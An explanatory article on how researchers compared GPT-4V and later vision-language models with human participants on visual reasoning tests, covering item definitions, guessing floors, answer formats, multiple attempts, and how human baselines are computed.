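# Comparing GPT-4V with Human Participants on Visual Reasoning Tasks

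## GPT-4V, visual reasoning tests and the data they produce

GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision) was a version of the language model GPT-4 that took images as well as text. OpenAI released it in autumn 2023. A user could upload a photograph, diagram or screenshot, type a question about it and receive a written answer. Within weeks, researchers began to give the model picture-based tests and compare its scores with those of human participants. These comparisons usually produce two percentages, one for the model and one for the humans, and their meaning depends on how the researchers chose the questions, collected the answers and marked them.

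OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and gave a first group of users access in March 2023, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in documents, using a large collection of text and images. It then adjusted the model to produce answers that human trainers preferred.

The public got access in two steps. On 25 September 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced a two-week rollout to paying ChatGPT users, so anyone testing the model had to type into a chat window. On 6 November, OpenAI opened image input to developers under the model name gpt-4-vision-preview, which let programs send pictures and collect replies. The developer version belonged to GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model announced the same day. A paper that reports on "GPT-4V" may therefore refer to either the chat product of October or the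 developer model of November.

OpenAI shut down gpt-4-vision-preview on 6 December 2024 and named GPT-4o as its replacement, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. As of December 2026, the last GPT-4o versions are due to close in January 2027, and OpenAI directs their users to its GPT-6 series. Researchers can no longer rerun the 2023 tests on gpt-4-vision-preview, so its published scores are a historical record.

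### What a visual reasoning test looks like

A visual reasoning test pairs a picture with a question that requires the solver to do more than name what the picture shows, for example by comparing two quantities or working out a rule.

Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4V coloured-grid puzzles in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*. In this sort of puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after the same unstated change, such as the removal of the topmost shape. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the "after" version without a list of options.

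In a block-tower item, the solver looks at a photograph of a few stacked coloured wooden blocks and judges whether the stack is stable. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2023) used such items to test GPT-4V and other models.

Chart questions make up a third family, and *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compares models with people on six tests of this kind. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 6,141 mathematical questions with pictures, includes an earlier example that asks for the difference between the largest and smallest bars in a bar chart. The largest bar, for Iceland, is at 100% and the smallest, for Cambodia, is at 52.4%, so the answer is 47.6. GPT-4V got this right. Google's chatbot Bard read both bars and subtracted correctly, but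 then "rounded" 47.6 to 47.7. Under right-or-wrong marking, it scored zero, the same as a model that had misread the chart.

### Items, trials and the guessing floor

The results fit into tables of the same shape whatever the pictures show. The two tables here use invented answers to four photographs of block towers. The first table contains three people's answers.

| Item | Correct answer | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
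|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 1 | stable | stable | stable | unstable |
| Tower 2 | unstable | unstable | stable | unstable |
| Tower 3 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| Tower 4 | stable | unstable | stable | stable |

The second holds the answers of one model, which received the same four photographs on three separate occasions, or runs.

| Item | Correct answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
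|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 1 | stable | stable | stable | stable |
| Tower 2 | unstable | stable | stable | stable |
| Tower 3 | unstable | stable | unstable | (refusal) |
| Tower 4 | stable | stable | stable | stable |

Each row is an item, which is one question with its picture or pictures. Each cell under a participant or a run is a trial, which is one solver's single attempt at one item. Each of the three people answered three of the four items correctly, an accuracy of 75%. The model answered two, three and two items correctly in its three runs, or 7 of 12 trials (58%).

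Researchers need to decide what counts as one item before they score a test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, gave GPT-4V ten spot-the-difference puzzles with ten differences in each, and the model found 14 differences. The score is 14% if each difference counts as an item, but if each puzzle does, the score can't be calculated from that total, which doesn't show whether the model found all ten differences in any puzzle.

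The correct answer to a tower question depends on whether the stack actually stands, while people decide the correct answers to many chart and diagram questions. Lu and colleagues wrote 736 new questions for MathVista and had three reviewers work on each set independently. The reviewers disagreed on the answers to six questions and settled those by discussion.

The two tables have similar columns, but in one they represent three participants and in the other three runs of a single model. The participants are different people with their own eyesight and schooling, so adding more of them gives a better estimate of how people in general do on these items. The runs vary mainly because the model generates its words partly at random, and adding more only gives a better estimate of how consistent this one model is.

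Real tables of human answers also have many missing entries. Lu and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned each of 1,000 MathVista questions to five workers. Each worker answered five questions in a sitting. The full table would have 1,000 rows and a column for every worker, and nearly all its cells would be empty.

The refusal in Run 3 is an invalid answer, meaning a reply that is not one of the permitted answers. The run scores 2 of 4 if the refusal counts as wrong and 2 of 3 if it is left out. On 20 questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Wu and colleagues recorded 11 correct answers from GPT-4V and four refusals, including one to a question about what an old lady was wearing. The score is 55% if the refusals count as wrong and 69% (11 of 16) if they are left out.

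Run 1 consists of the word "stable" four times. It scores 50%, and the model could have produced it without any picture. That score is the guessing floor, the accuracy to expect from answering at random or always giving the same answer. The floor is 50% with two options and equal numbers of stable and unstable towers, 25% with four equally common options, and close to zero for a puzzle in which the solver must draw a whole grid. A raw score is hard to interpret without its floor. Wu and colleagues converted sounds into pictures of their frequencies and asked GPT-4V to choose each sound's source from four options. It got 5 of 20 correct, the score expected from guessing. It also scored at the floor on depth images, with 4 of 20 correct on questions with five options.

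MathVista mixes multiple-choice questions with questions that call for a number, and the score from guessing depends on the method used. Lu and colleagues calculated a baseline of 17.9% for choosing options at random and leaving the numerical questions blank, and one of 26.3% for always giving the most common answer to each type of question (for example, "2" wherever the answer is a whole number). GPT-4V scored 49.9% and people scored 60.3%. The model's score was 83% of the human score, but its margin over the higher baseline was only 69% of the human margin.

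Even the higher guessing floor is probably too low a baseline for a solver that sees the picture. Text-only GPT-4, which received two worked examples and the questions without their images, scored 29.2%. The wording of some questions evidently gives away part of the answer, which no guessing rule accounts for.

### Three meanings of "batch"

Below, "batch" means either the items that one participant sees, such as the five MathVista questions in a worker's sitting, or a set of items that researchers score together, such as the 1,000 questions used to calculate the figure of 49.9%. Programmers may also use "batch" for several items in a single message to the model, which is called a "combined prompt" here.

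Combined prompts need a separate name because they change the task. For example, the model has to match each question to its image, which a single-item prompt does not require. When Wu and colleagues put four images into one prompt, they labelled each question with the position of its image.

Other items in the prompt also influence GPT-4V's answer. In the same experiment, the first three images came with solved questions and only the fourth question was open. With these examples, GPT-4V's score rose from 11 to 16 out of 20 on the GQA questions, and from 16 to 17 on VQAv2, another set of questions about photographs. Solved examples help more than unsolved items would, but the gain on GQA is large enough to show that other items in the prompt can change a score. They can also lower it. Mitchell and colleagues noticed details from their one solved example in GPT-4V's wrong answers.

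Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4V to match four sound pictures to four labels. The answers constrain one another, since three correct matches determine the fourth. A guesser who uses each label once has a 1 in 24 chance of getting all four right, compared with 1 in 256 on four separate questions with four options each. The average number of correct guesses is one out of four in both cases, but the spread of results differs, so treating the matches as four independent trials would be a mistake.

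The usual precaution is to open a new conversation for every item, so that the model carries nothing over from earlier ones. This leaves an asymmetry, because human participants remember the earlier items in a sitting and may improve or tire as they go.

### Why the early test sets were small

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-4V between 7 and 15 October 2023, about three weeks before developers could use it through an API. They gave it 1,000 of MathVista's 6,141 questions, sampled to resemble the whole collection. They entered the questions by hand in the ChatGPT window, with the same wording they had used for other image-reading models, and recorded the reply from a single round of chat without giving feedback.

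The set was large enough to break the results down by question type, and the gap between GPT-4V and people varied. GPT-4V was slightly ahead on geometry problems (50.5% against 48.4%) and textbook questions (65.2% against 63.2%). It was well behind on arithmetic word problems (57.5% against 73.0%) and further behind on general questions about images (38.0% against 55.9%). The overall gap of 10.4 points therefore depends partly on how many questions of each type the set contains.

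Most early studies did not have the resources to test 1,000 items. Wu and colleagues, also working in October 2023, assembled 656 test instances by hand across a wide range of tasks, generally with 20 per task and sometimes 10. They acknowledged that more instances would have made their estimates more accurate, but said they sampled only a part "due to the high labor cost". On a 20-item task, each answer changes the score by five percentage points. On VQAv2, GPT-4V got 16 right and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat got 15. The study had no human participants; its "human evaluation" consisted of people marking the models' answers.

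Marking took much of that labour, because GPT-4V tended to reply in full sentences and the standard scoring programs were designed for answers of a word or two. For example, when GPT-4V was asked in a GQA question what kind of watercraft was underneath an airplane, it replied that the watercraft were sailboats. A program that required an exact match with "sailboat" would have marked this wrong. On the 20 VQAv2 questions, automatic scoring gave GPT-4V 0.0, while hand marking gave it 16 correct. On a set about text in images, automatic scoring again gave 0.0, while hand marking gave all 20 correct. Both methods gave 85% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Automatic scoring would have ranked GPT-4V below Qwen-VL-Chat on most of these sets, but hand marking ranked it higher on all of them except GQA, where the refusals lowered its score.

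Lu and colleagues reduced the work of marking by having the text-only GPT-4 extract the short answer from each long reply. In a trial on 200 replies, it did so correctly more than 99.5% of the time.

With the programming interface, researchers no longer had to type in each item, but they could make only a limited number of requests a day. Developers in *Vision restrictions for API*, a November 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum, reported a limit of 100. At that rate, a single pass through 1,000 items takes ten days, slightly longer than Lu and colleagues had needed by hand. The limit later rose to between 500 and 2,000 requests a day, depending on the customer's usage tier.

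Testing GPT-4V on simple items cost little. OpenAI charged $0.00765 for an image of 1,080 by 1,080 pixels, so the images for 1,000 single-image items cost $7.65, plus the charge for text. Costs rose when an item needed several images, when researchers wanted repeated runs, and most of all when a person had to read every reply. Mitchell and colleagues cited the cost of running GPT-4V on a collection of 480 grid puzzles and tested it instead on 48 extremely simple ones. The makers of the collection had written these to check that human participants were paying attention.

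## Accuracy on a batch of tasks

Batch accuracy is the share of the items in a batch that a solver answers correctly. Number the items from 1 to n, and let c be 1 for an item whose answer counts as correct and 0 for any other item. Batch accuracy A is the sum of these values divided by the number of items:

A = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

For a group of people, researchers can replace each c with the share of participants who got that item right. Suppose 9 of 10 people solve one item and 10 of 20 solve another. Averaging 90% and 50% gives 70%. Pooling all the answers gives 19 out of 30, or 63%, which is lower because more people attempted the harder item. The two methods give the same result if every item has the same number of answers.

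The formula doesn't define when c equals 1, so researchers have to decide how many attempts a solver gets, what form the answer takes and how to judge it. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, people and GPT-4V worked on the same 48 puzzles under partly different rules, so their accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing the rules.

### The puzzles of ARC and ConceptARC

The puzzles are based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic knowledge about objects, small quantities and simple geometry. He excluded language, which makes it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling similar text from its training data.

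ARC proved very hard for computers. In a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, the winning program solved 21% of 100 hidden puzzles. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, raised two objections to ARC as a test. Many of its puzzles are difficult even for people, so real progress may not show in the scores. Also, a program that solves one counting puzzle may have used a trick that works only on that puzzle, so a single success is weak evidence that it can count.

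Their alternative, ConceptARC, covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles for each. The puzzles within a concept vary widely. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape. In another, a grey line runs down the grid, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 items.

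Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their prompts with a puzzle that starts from a ragged green shape on a black background. The shape spans five rows and four columns but has gaps. In the "after" grid, a solid green rectangle covers all 20 cells of that area. A second pair shows the same change with a yellow shape. To transform a new grid correctly, the solver has to notice that the colour is irrelevant and that the rectangle must be just large enough to enclose the shape.

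GPT-4V received this puzzle as pictures of the grids, and text-only GPT-4 received it as rows of digits, with 0 for black and 3 for green. The top row of the green shape is [0 3 0 3 0 0] before the change and [0 3 3 3 3 0] after it.

### The results on 48 minimal puzzles

Mitchell and colleagues gave GPT-4V 48 attention checks, three "minimal" puzzles for each concept. In the study by Moskvichev and colleagues, most participants worked through 17 puzzles, three of them minimal. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of those three from the main results, which removed 12 of the 482 participants.

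Mitchell and colleagues calculated the human score from that study's data, using the answers of all 482 participants. These include the 12 who failed the checks and another 55 whom Moskvichev and colleagues had excluded for empty or nonsensical explanations, so those exclusions did not inflate the score. If every participant answered three minimal items, the score is based on about 1,450 trials, or 30 per item.

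| Solver | Form of the puzzles | Accuracy | Items solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | pictures | 0.95 | (average over participants) |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | digits | 0.69 | 33 of 48 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0.5 | digits | 0.65 | 31 of 48 |
| GPT-4V, no solved example | pictures | 0.25 | 12 of 48 |
| GPT-4V, one solved example | pictures | 0.23 | 11 of 48 |

The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of each word is. At zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word. Developers could not set GPT-4V's temperature at the time, so its two rows differ in other ways.

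GPT-4V solved about a quarter of the puzzles that the test makers considered easy enough to use as attention checks for people. The score expected from guessing is slightly above zero, because Moskvichev and colleagues found a few ConceptARC puzzles that can be solved by copying the test grid unchanged.

Text-only GPT-4's accuracy depends heavily on the batch. It scored 0.33 on the 480 regular items, less than half its score on the minimal ones, while human accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. The accuracy of the winning Kaggle program, which searches through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, fell from 0.81 to 0.52. Mitchell and colleagues did not run GPT-4V on the regular items but expected it to do considerably worse than text-only GPT-4, as it had on the minimal ones.

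The prompt also affects accuracy. Moskvichev and colleagues had tested GPT-4 on the same 480 items with a bare prompt and no solved example, and it scored 0.19 at temperature 0 and 0.25 at temperature 0.5. With detailed instructions and one solved example, it scored 0.33 at both temperatures.

GPT-4V solved 12 of the 48 puzzles without the solved example (0.25) and 11 with it (0.23), a difference far too small to show which condition was better. It solved seven puzzles in both conditions, five only without the example and four only with it, and never solved the other 32. Its outcome therefore differed between conditions on nine puzzles, even though the scores were similar.

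### What counted as a correct answer

People answered by colouring the cells of an empty grid on screen, and a single wrong cell made the answer wrong. Text-only GPT-4 had to write out the whole grid in digits, which is about equally strict.

GPT-4V only had to describe the output grid in words and give its dimensions. Mitchell and colleagues chose this format because the model could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into text, using either colour names or digits. The solved example in their prompt indicates how much detail they wanted. Its answer describes the output as the same pink object as in the input, shifted one cell to the right, in a 6-by-6 grid, without listing the pink cells. A person who understood that puzzle could still fail by misplacing one cell. Moskvichev and colleagues found many such slips among human errors, including grids that were one row or column too small or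 too large.

The word format was therefore probably more lenient. GPT-4V had trouble transcribing grids, so requiring it to draw its answers might have lowered its score and is unlikely to have raised it. The 70-percentage-point gap between people and GPT-4V may be an underestimate in this respect.

GPT-4V often stated the rule behind the puzzle as well, but Mitchell and colleagues marked only its description of the output grid, regardless of whether the rule was correct. Human participants explained their solutions only after solving a puzzle, and the quality of the explanation did not affect their score for that puzzle either.

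*Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports similar mismatches, found by checking the model's reasoning by hand on several sets of questions, including ARC puzzles and MathVista. Every set contained correct answers with faulty reasoning. Some wrong answers also followed sound reasoning, most often on ARC and MathVista. An accuracy of 0.25 on grid puzzles therefore measures how often GPT-4V's outputs were acceptable, and it may have worked out the rule more or less often than that.

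### How many guesses each solver had

People and text-only GPT-4 had up to three attempts at each test grid. When GPT-4 answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked for another answer, at most twice. The prompts for GPT-4V contain the same instruction to repeat the request up to two times, in both conditions. All the accuracies in the table therefore allow up to three guesses, so none is a pass@1 score, which counts only the first attempt.

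Extra attempts can raise a score a lot. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, a solver will solve an item within three attempts 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Real attempts are not independent, since someone who has misunderstood a puzzle may well repeat the mistake, but a second try helps a lot when someone has only miscounted a row. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the human score on the 480 regular items falls from 91% to 73% when only first attempts count.

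The equal number of guesses makes the comparison fairer, though the human participants had more practice than GPT-4V. They began with two very simple training puzzles, which they could attempt as often as they liked, and became more familiar with the format as they worked. GPT-4V had at most one solved example.

### What differed between the two GPT-4V conditions

Mitchell and colleagues first tested GPT-4V through OpenAI's API with a solved example. They suspected the example was hurting its performance, so they then tried the puzzles without it, but the score barely changed.

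However, the second condition also changed other things. The researchers ran it in OpenAI's web application, where they sent the pairs of grids one at a time and the model could comment on each pair before receiving the next. Through the programming interface, it received all the pairs before it replied. The researchers asked for a description of the rule along with the output grid in the web application, but only for the grid through the interface. After an error in the web application, they told the model only that it was incorrect and should try again. Through the interface, they also supplied the start of its next reply, an apology followed by the promise of a better answer.

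Removing the example may have raised accuracy while one of the other changes lowered it, or the reverse. The scores of 0.25 and 0.23 cannot separate these effects. But because two rather different procedures gave nearly the same score, it is less likely that one unlucky prompt caused the low accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues had also looked for a favourable way to show the puzzles. They tried one image for the whole puzzle, then one for each pair of grids, and then one for each grid. Only the last produced any correct solutions in these early trials, so they adopted it.

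### Pictures against text

Text-only GPT-4 solved three times as many minimal puzzles as GPT-4V, so the model with image input was further from the human score. Some researchers had argued that it was unfair to compare people, who see the grids, with a model that reads them as digits. Their argument implied that image input would narrow the gap.

The 0.46 drop in accuracy from text puzzles (0.69) to picture puzzles (0.23) can't be attributed to pictures alone, because the model and the answer format also changed. The text puzzles went to a GPT-4 model from June 2023 and required answers in digits, while the picture puzzles went to the newer gpt-4-vision-preview and required a description. Still, the model's failure to transcribe grids suggests that reading the pictures was a large part of the problem, since a solver that can't tell which cells are filled has little chance of finding the rule.

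In a follow-up that removed the difference between models, *Abstract Understanding of Core-Knowledge Concepts*, Palmarini and Mitchell (2024) compared people with GPT-4V on visual tasks about objects, their motion, their spatial arrangement and small numbers. They gave GPT-4V the tasks as pictures, as text, and as a mixture of the two. They concluded that GPT-4V still lacked people's flexibility in relating different situations through new abstractions.

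In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found the same advantage for text on 130 puzzles from MiniARC, a version of ARC in which every grid is 5 by 5. Each puzzle had three solved pairs and three test grids. GPT-4V got 1.3% of the test grids right when it saw the grids as coloured pictures, and 12.2% when the pictures showed numbers in place of colours. Text-only GPT-4 got 33.1%.

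These scores are lower than those of Mitchell and colleagues, probably in part because Qiu and colleagues required GPT-4V to write out every cell of the output as a digit, which Mitchell and colleagues had avoided. MiniARC is also a different set of puzzles, and its makers published no human results for it. The results support the finding that GPT-4V did worse with pictures than GPT-4 did with text, but they don't measure the gap between GPT-4V and people.

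Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4V propose a rule, which text-only GPT-4 turned into a computer program that produced the output grid. With coloured pictures, this raised the score from 1.3% to 6.0%. When GPT-4V applied its own rules, it scored 0.5%, so it evidently found some correct rules that it could not carry out. But using a program had two advantages: the program worked on the exact digits of the test grid, and GPT-4V could propose up to five rules in each of three rounds. With numbered pictures, the program scored 9.7%, slightly below the 12.2% GPT-4V scored when asked for the output directly.

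Qiu and colleagues also score MiniARC by puzzle, counting a puzzle as solved only if all three of its test grids are right. By that rule, text-only GPT-4 drops from 33.1% to 13.8%, and GPT-4V drops from 12.2% to 3.8% with numbers and from 1.3% to zero with colours.

### Newer models on simple picture tests

The gap in accuracy between text and pictures was still large in 2025. Beger and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 77% of ConceptARC's regular items as text but 6% as pictures. Its picture score rose to 29% when it could run its own image-processing code.

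Grid puzzles require a solver both to see the picture and to find a rule. In *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) tried to minimize the need to find a rule. Their computer-generated test has 6,000 pictures of simple shapes, divided into 30 families of 200. The questions include how many circles there are and which outline matches a shape. Each family has 20 difficulty levels, which differ mostly in the number of objects.

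| Model | Accuracy on Percept-V |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.2% |
| o4-mini | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | 6.4% |

GPT-4o, the replacement for gpt-4-vision-preview, ranks low in the table. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored more than twice as high. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the table is weak evidence of the limits of current systems.

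Ghosh and colleagues also gave randomly chosen questions to 16 college students and ran the models on the same questions. The students scored more than 26 percentage points above the best model. The widest gap was on questions about which colours appear in a picture, where the students got 90% right and the best model got 6.7%. The models often confused similar colours such as turquoise and blue, even though the picture included a key.

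An average over such different questions hides large differences in accuracy. Gemma-4-31B answered all 200 circle-counting questions correctly but only 5.5% of the colour-naming questions. The number of objects matters just as much. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 29.8% on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 6.4% on the harder half, so its overall 18.1% would have been quite different if Ghosh and colleagues had stopped at ten objects or gone on to forty.

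Adding one solved example lowered the scores of all four proprietary models, and GPT-4o's average over skills fell from 29% to 18%. The models confused details of the example with the picture they had to judge. Mitchell and colleagues had suspected that solved examples hurt GPT-4V too, but Wu and colleagues had found that they helped GPT-4V answer questions about photographs. Whether examples help seems to depend on the kind of picture, and a test that uses only one prompt format can't show this.

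By contrast, when Ghosh and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on 60,000 new pictures from the same 30 families, its accuracy on Percept-V rose from 18% to 84%. Its scores on two other tests of basic perception, which use real images, hardly changed, going from 73.9% to 77.6% on one and from 46.3% to 46.0% on the other. High batch accuracy on Percept-V may therefore reflect familiarity with its picture types.

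More recent tests have included stronger models, but people still score far higher. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 items that need little language or knowledge. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. The gap is wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has five items for each of 17 kinds of task, such as counting the separate connected parts of a drawing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved two items even without the pictures. The six models tested mostly solved different items, much as GPT-4V did in its two conditions.

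Scores this low partly reflect how researchers choose the items. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) consists of 235 problems selected because they are easy for people and hard for current models. None of the models tested got more than 60% on its fine-grained perception tasks, which include counting objects. Gemma-4-31B got a perfect score on Percept-V's circles, so the low scores don't reflect a general inability to count. Testing models on problems chosen to be hard for them reveals weaknesses but exaggerates how often they would fail on ordinary pictures.

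*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) avoids part of this problem by establishing, without reference to model performance, that ordinary people can solve each task. Models still show consistent weaknesses across its seven categories of perception task. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026), a test with 522 tasks on images and video, 24 models failed 8,573 times on the first attempt, about two-thirds of all first attempts if every model tried every task. Misperception was the main cause of 66% of the failures on images. The most common errors were mistaking which way something faced and misidentifying an object or person. Claude Opus 5 assigned these causes after seeing the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, so this breakdown depends on one model's judgement of other models' mistakes.

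## What the human score measures

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare a model against, such as the 95% on ConceptARC's minimal puzzles. It depends on who took part, how many attempts they had, whose answers the researchers kept and how they combined those answers. Changing one of these can move the baseline by more than ten points, which may decide whether a model counts as better or worse than people.

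### Average, majority and best

The table below contains invented results for five people on four items, each with two possible answers.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Item 2 | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Item 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |
| Item 4 | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |
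| Score | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The participants gave 12 right answers out of 20, so their average score was 60%. The best participants, A and B, scored 75%, and the middle participant (the 50th percentile) scored 50%. The majority answer was right on every item, so it scored 100%. A model that got three of the four items right would beat the average, tie with the best participants and score below the majority answer.

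Majority voting helps here because the five people made their mistakes on different items. It hurts when most people make the same mistake. If B had also missed Item 4, the average would have dropped only to 55%, but the majority score would have dropped to 75%.

Researchers can also take the best attempt at each item, whoever made it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, uses this rule for its expert baseline, with at least two experts per task. The resulting score may be higher than any single expert's.

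On ARC, the human score depends heavily on whether it measures average accuracy or the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on all 800 public ARC puzzles, with about 11 people per puzzle. Given up to three attempts, people averaged 76.2% on the 400 easier puzzles and 64.2% on the 400 harder ones. But 98.8% of the puzzles in each set were solved by at least one person, so the two sets look equally easy by that measure.

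The share of puzzles solved by at least one person also rises with the number of people who try. If only 20% of people can solve a puzzle, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will solve it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). LeGris and colleagues use the 98.8% as evidence that nearly all the puzzles are solvable, and it is good evidence for that, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) had 517 people explore small grid environments and answer questions about them, with 20 attempts per problem. Its human score is the 80th percentile on each problem, because the researchers thought that low scores often reflected a lack of effort. The paper calls this the average engaged human, but "average" is misleading for such a demanding baseline. If answers had been marked simply as right or wrong, a problem would have counted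 as solved once slightly more than a fifth of people solved it.

### Percentiles on VisualPuzzles

Percentiles of whole-test scores can show how much people differ. *VisualPuzzles* (Song, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports three such percentiles for a test of 1,168 multiple-choice puzzles that require little specialist knowledge. Each puzzle has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Seventy college-level volunteers each solved a random subset without tools or internet access, taking an average of 78 seconds per puzzle.

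| Solver | Algorithmic | Analogical | Deductive | Inductive | Spatial | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 95th percentile | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 100.0% | 89.3% |
| People, 50th percentile | 88.0% | 66.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| People, 5th percentile | 68.1% | 25.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 59.1% | 57.5% |
| o4-mini | 65.3% | 68.7% | 75.5% | 33.0% | 45.5% | 57.0% |
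| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 58.3% | 49.0% | 27.3% | 26.2% | 41.3% |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score of any model tested, half a point below the 5th percentile of people. A human average of about 75% would have shown that o4-mini was behind, but not that nearly every participant did better.

The picture is different within categories. o4-mini beat the 5th percentile in three of the five, and on analogies it beat the middle participant.

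The percentiles for single categories are also unreliable. With 70 participants, the 5th percentile depends on the three or four lowest scorers. On inductive puzzles, it is 0%, well below the score expected from guessing. Someone who guesses on ten such puzzles has a 6% chance of getting them all wrong, compared with 42% on three puzzles. Some volunteers therefore probably saw very few inductive puzzles or did not try hard. The volunteers also attempted different subsets of the puzzles, so some of the spread in scores may reflect differences between the puzzles rather than the people.

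Song and colleagues ran each model with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning, and reported the better score. This favours the models slightly, so it can't explain why they did worse than people. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how systems from late 2026 would perform.

### One guess or three on ConceptARC

People scored 91% on ConceptARC's regular items with up to three guesses, according to Moskvichev and colleagues. Beger and colleagues used unpublished data from the same study to calculate a first-attempt score of 73%. On the text version, o3 scored 77% in a single attempt. Beger and colleagues compared this with people's first-attempt score and concluded that o3 matched or surpassed people, but it was 14 points below their three-guess score.

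Studies that recorded every attempt suggest that the extra attempts explain most of the 18-point difference. LeGris and colleagues found that accuracy on the easier puzzles rose from 59.9% after one attempt to 72.6% after two and 76.2% after three, a gain of 16.3 points. On the harder puzzles, the gain was 16.4 points. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), which tested 220 people online on ARC puzzles, found a gain of 13.3 points from the second attempt and 4.0 from the third.

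However, these gains started from lower first-attempt scores, which left more room to improve. Extra attempts corrected 41% of first-attempt failures on the easier ARC puzzles and 31% on the harder ones. To account for the whole difference on ConceptARC, they would have had to correct 67% (18 of 27 points). This is plausible, because ConceptARC's puzzles are simpler and many human errors were slips that a second try could fix, but there may also be other causes.

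Exclusions could explain part of the fall from 91% to 73%, but not all of it. The 91% score leaves out 67 of the 482 participants. Assuming these 67 answered as many items as everyone else, including them would lower the score to 85% if they got half of the items right, and to 78% if they got none right.

The two scores may also come from different sets of answers. Moskvichev and colleagues kept 204 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 211 from Prolific, another recruitment website, while Beger and colleagues mention only Prolific and give a total of about 4,175 answers. At 12 regular items each, the Prolific participants would have given about 2,500 answers and both groups together about 5,000, so neither figure matches the reported total. The guesses probably account for most of the gap, but their exact share can't be calculated unless both scores come from the same answers.

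The drop in the human score from three guesses to one also varies by concept. It is 8 points for "clean up" puzzles (97% to 89%) and 27 points for counting puzzles (88% to 61%). Clean up puzzles involve removing stray cells or repairing a pattern. A single correction for the number of guesses would therefore be wrong for many concepts.

People and programs can differ in effort even when they make the same number of submissions. LeGris and colleagues compared people with a program built on GPT-4o. The program solved 42.0% of the harder puzzles within two submissions, while people averaged 60.2%. The program generated about 8,000 pieces of code and chose what to submit by majority vote.

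### Recruitment, effort and practice

Where participants are recruited can affect how many of them make a serious attempt. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 63 of the 267 people they recruited through Mechanical Turk (24%), but only 4 of 215 from Prolific (2%). They noted that pretending to fail a puzzle was always quicker than trying to solve it. Without exclusions, the human score would have partly measured how many people pretended to fail.

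ConceptARC's minimal puzzles, used as attention checks, could also exclude people who were trying hard but were bad at such puzzles. Only 12 people failed them, which limits the possible effect on the human score.

To encourage effort, LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, plus $1 if they solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described their solution adequately. Even so, 242 of the 946 people assigned to the harder puzzles did not finish. The researchers therefore calculated average accuracy twice, counting the missing results first as failures and then as successes. This gave 55.9% and 68.9% on the harder puzzles, but 73.3% and 77.2% on the easier ones, where fewer people dropped out. Neither extreme is realistic, since people also leave because of technical problems or lack of time.

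Participants had no time limit for individual puzzles. They averaged 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on the easier set and 6 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one. A five-minute limit would probably have widened the gap between the two sets.

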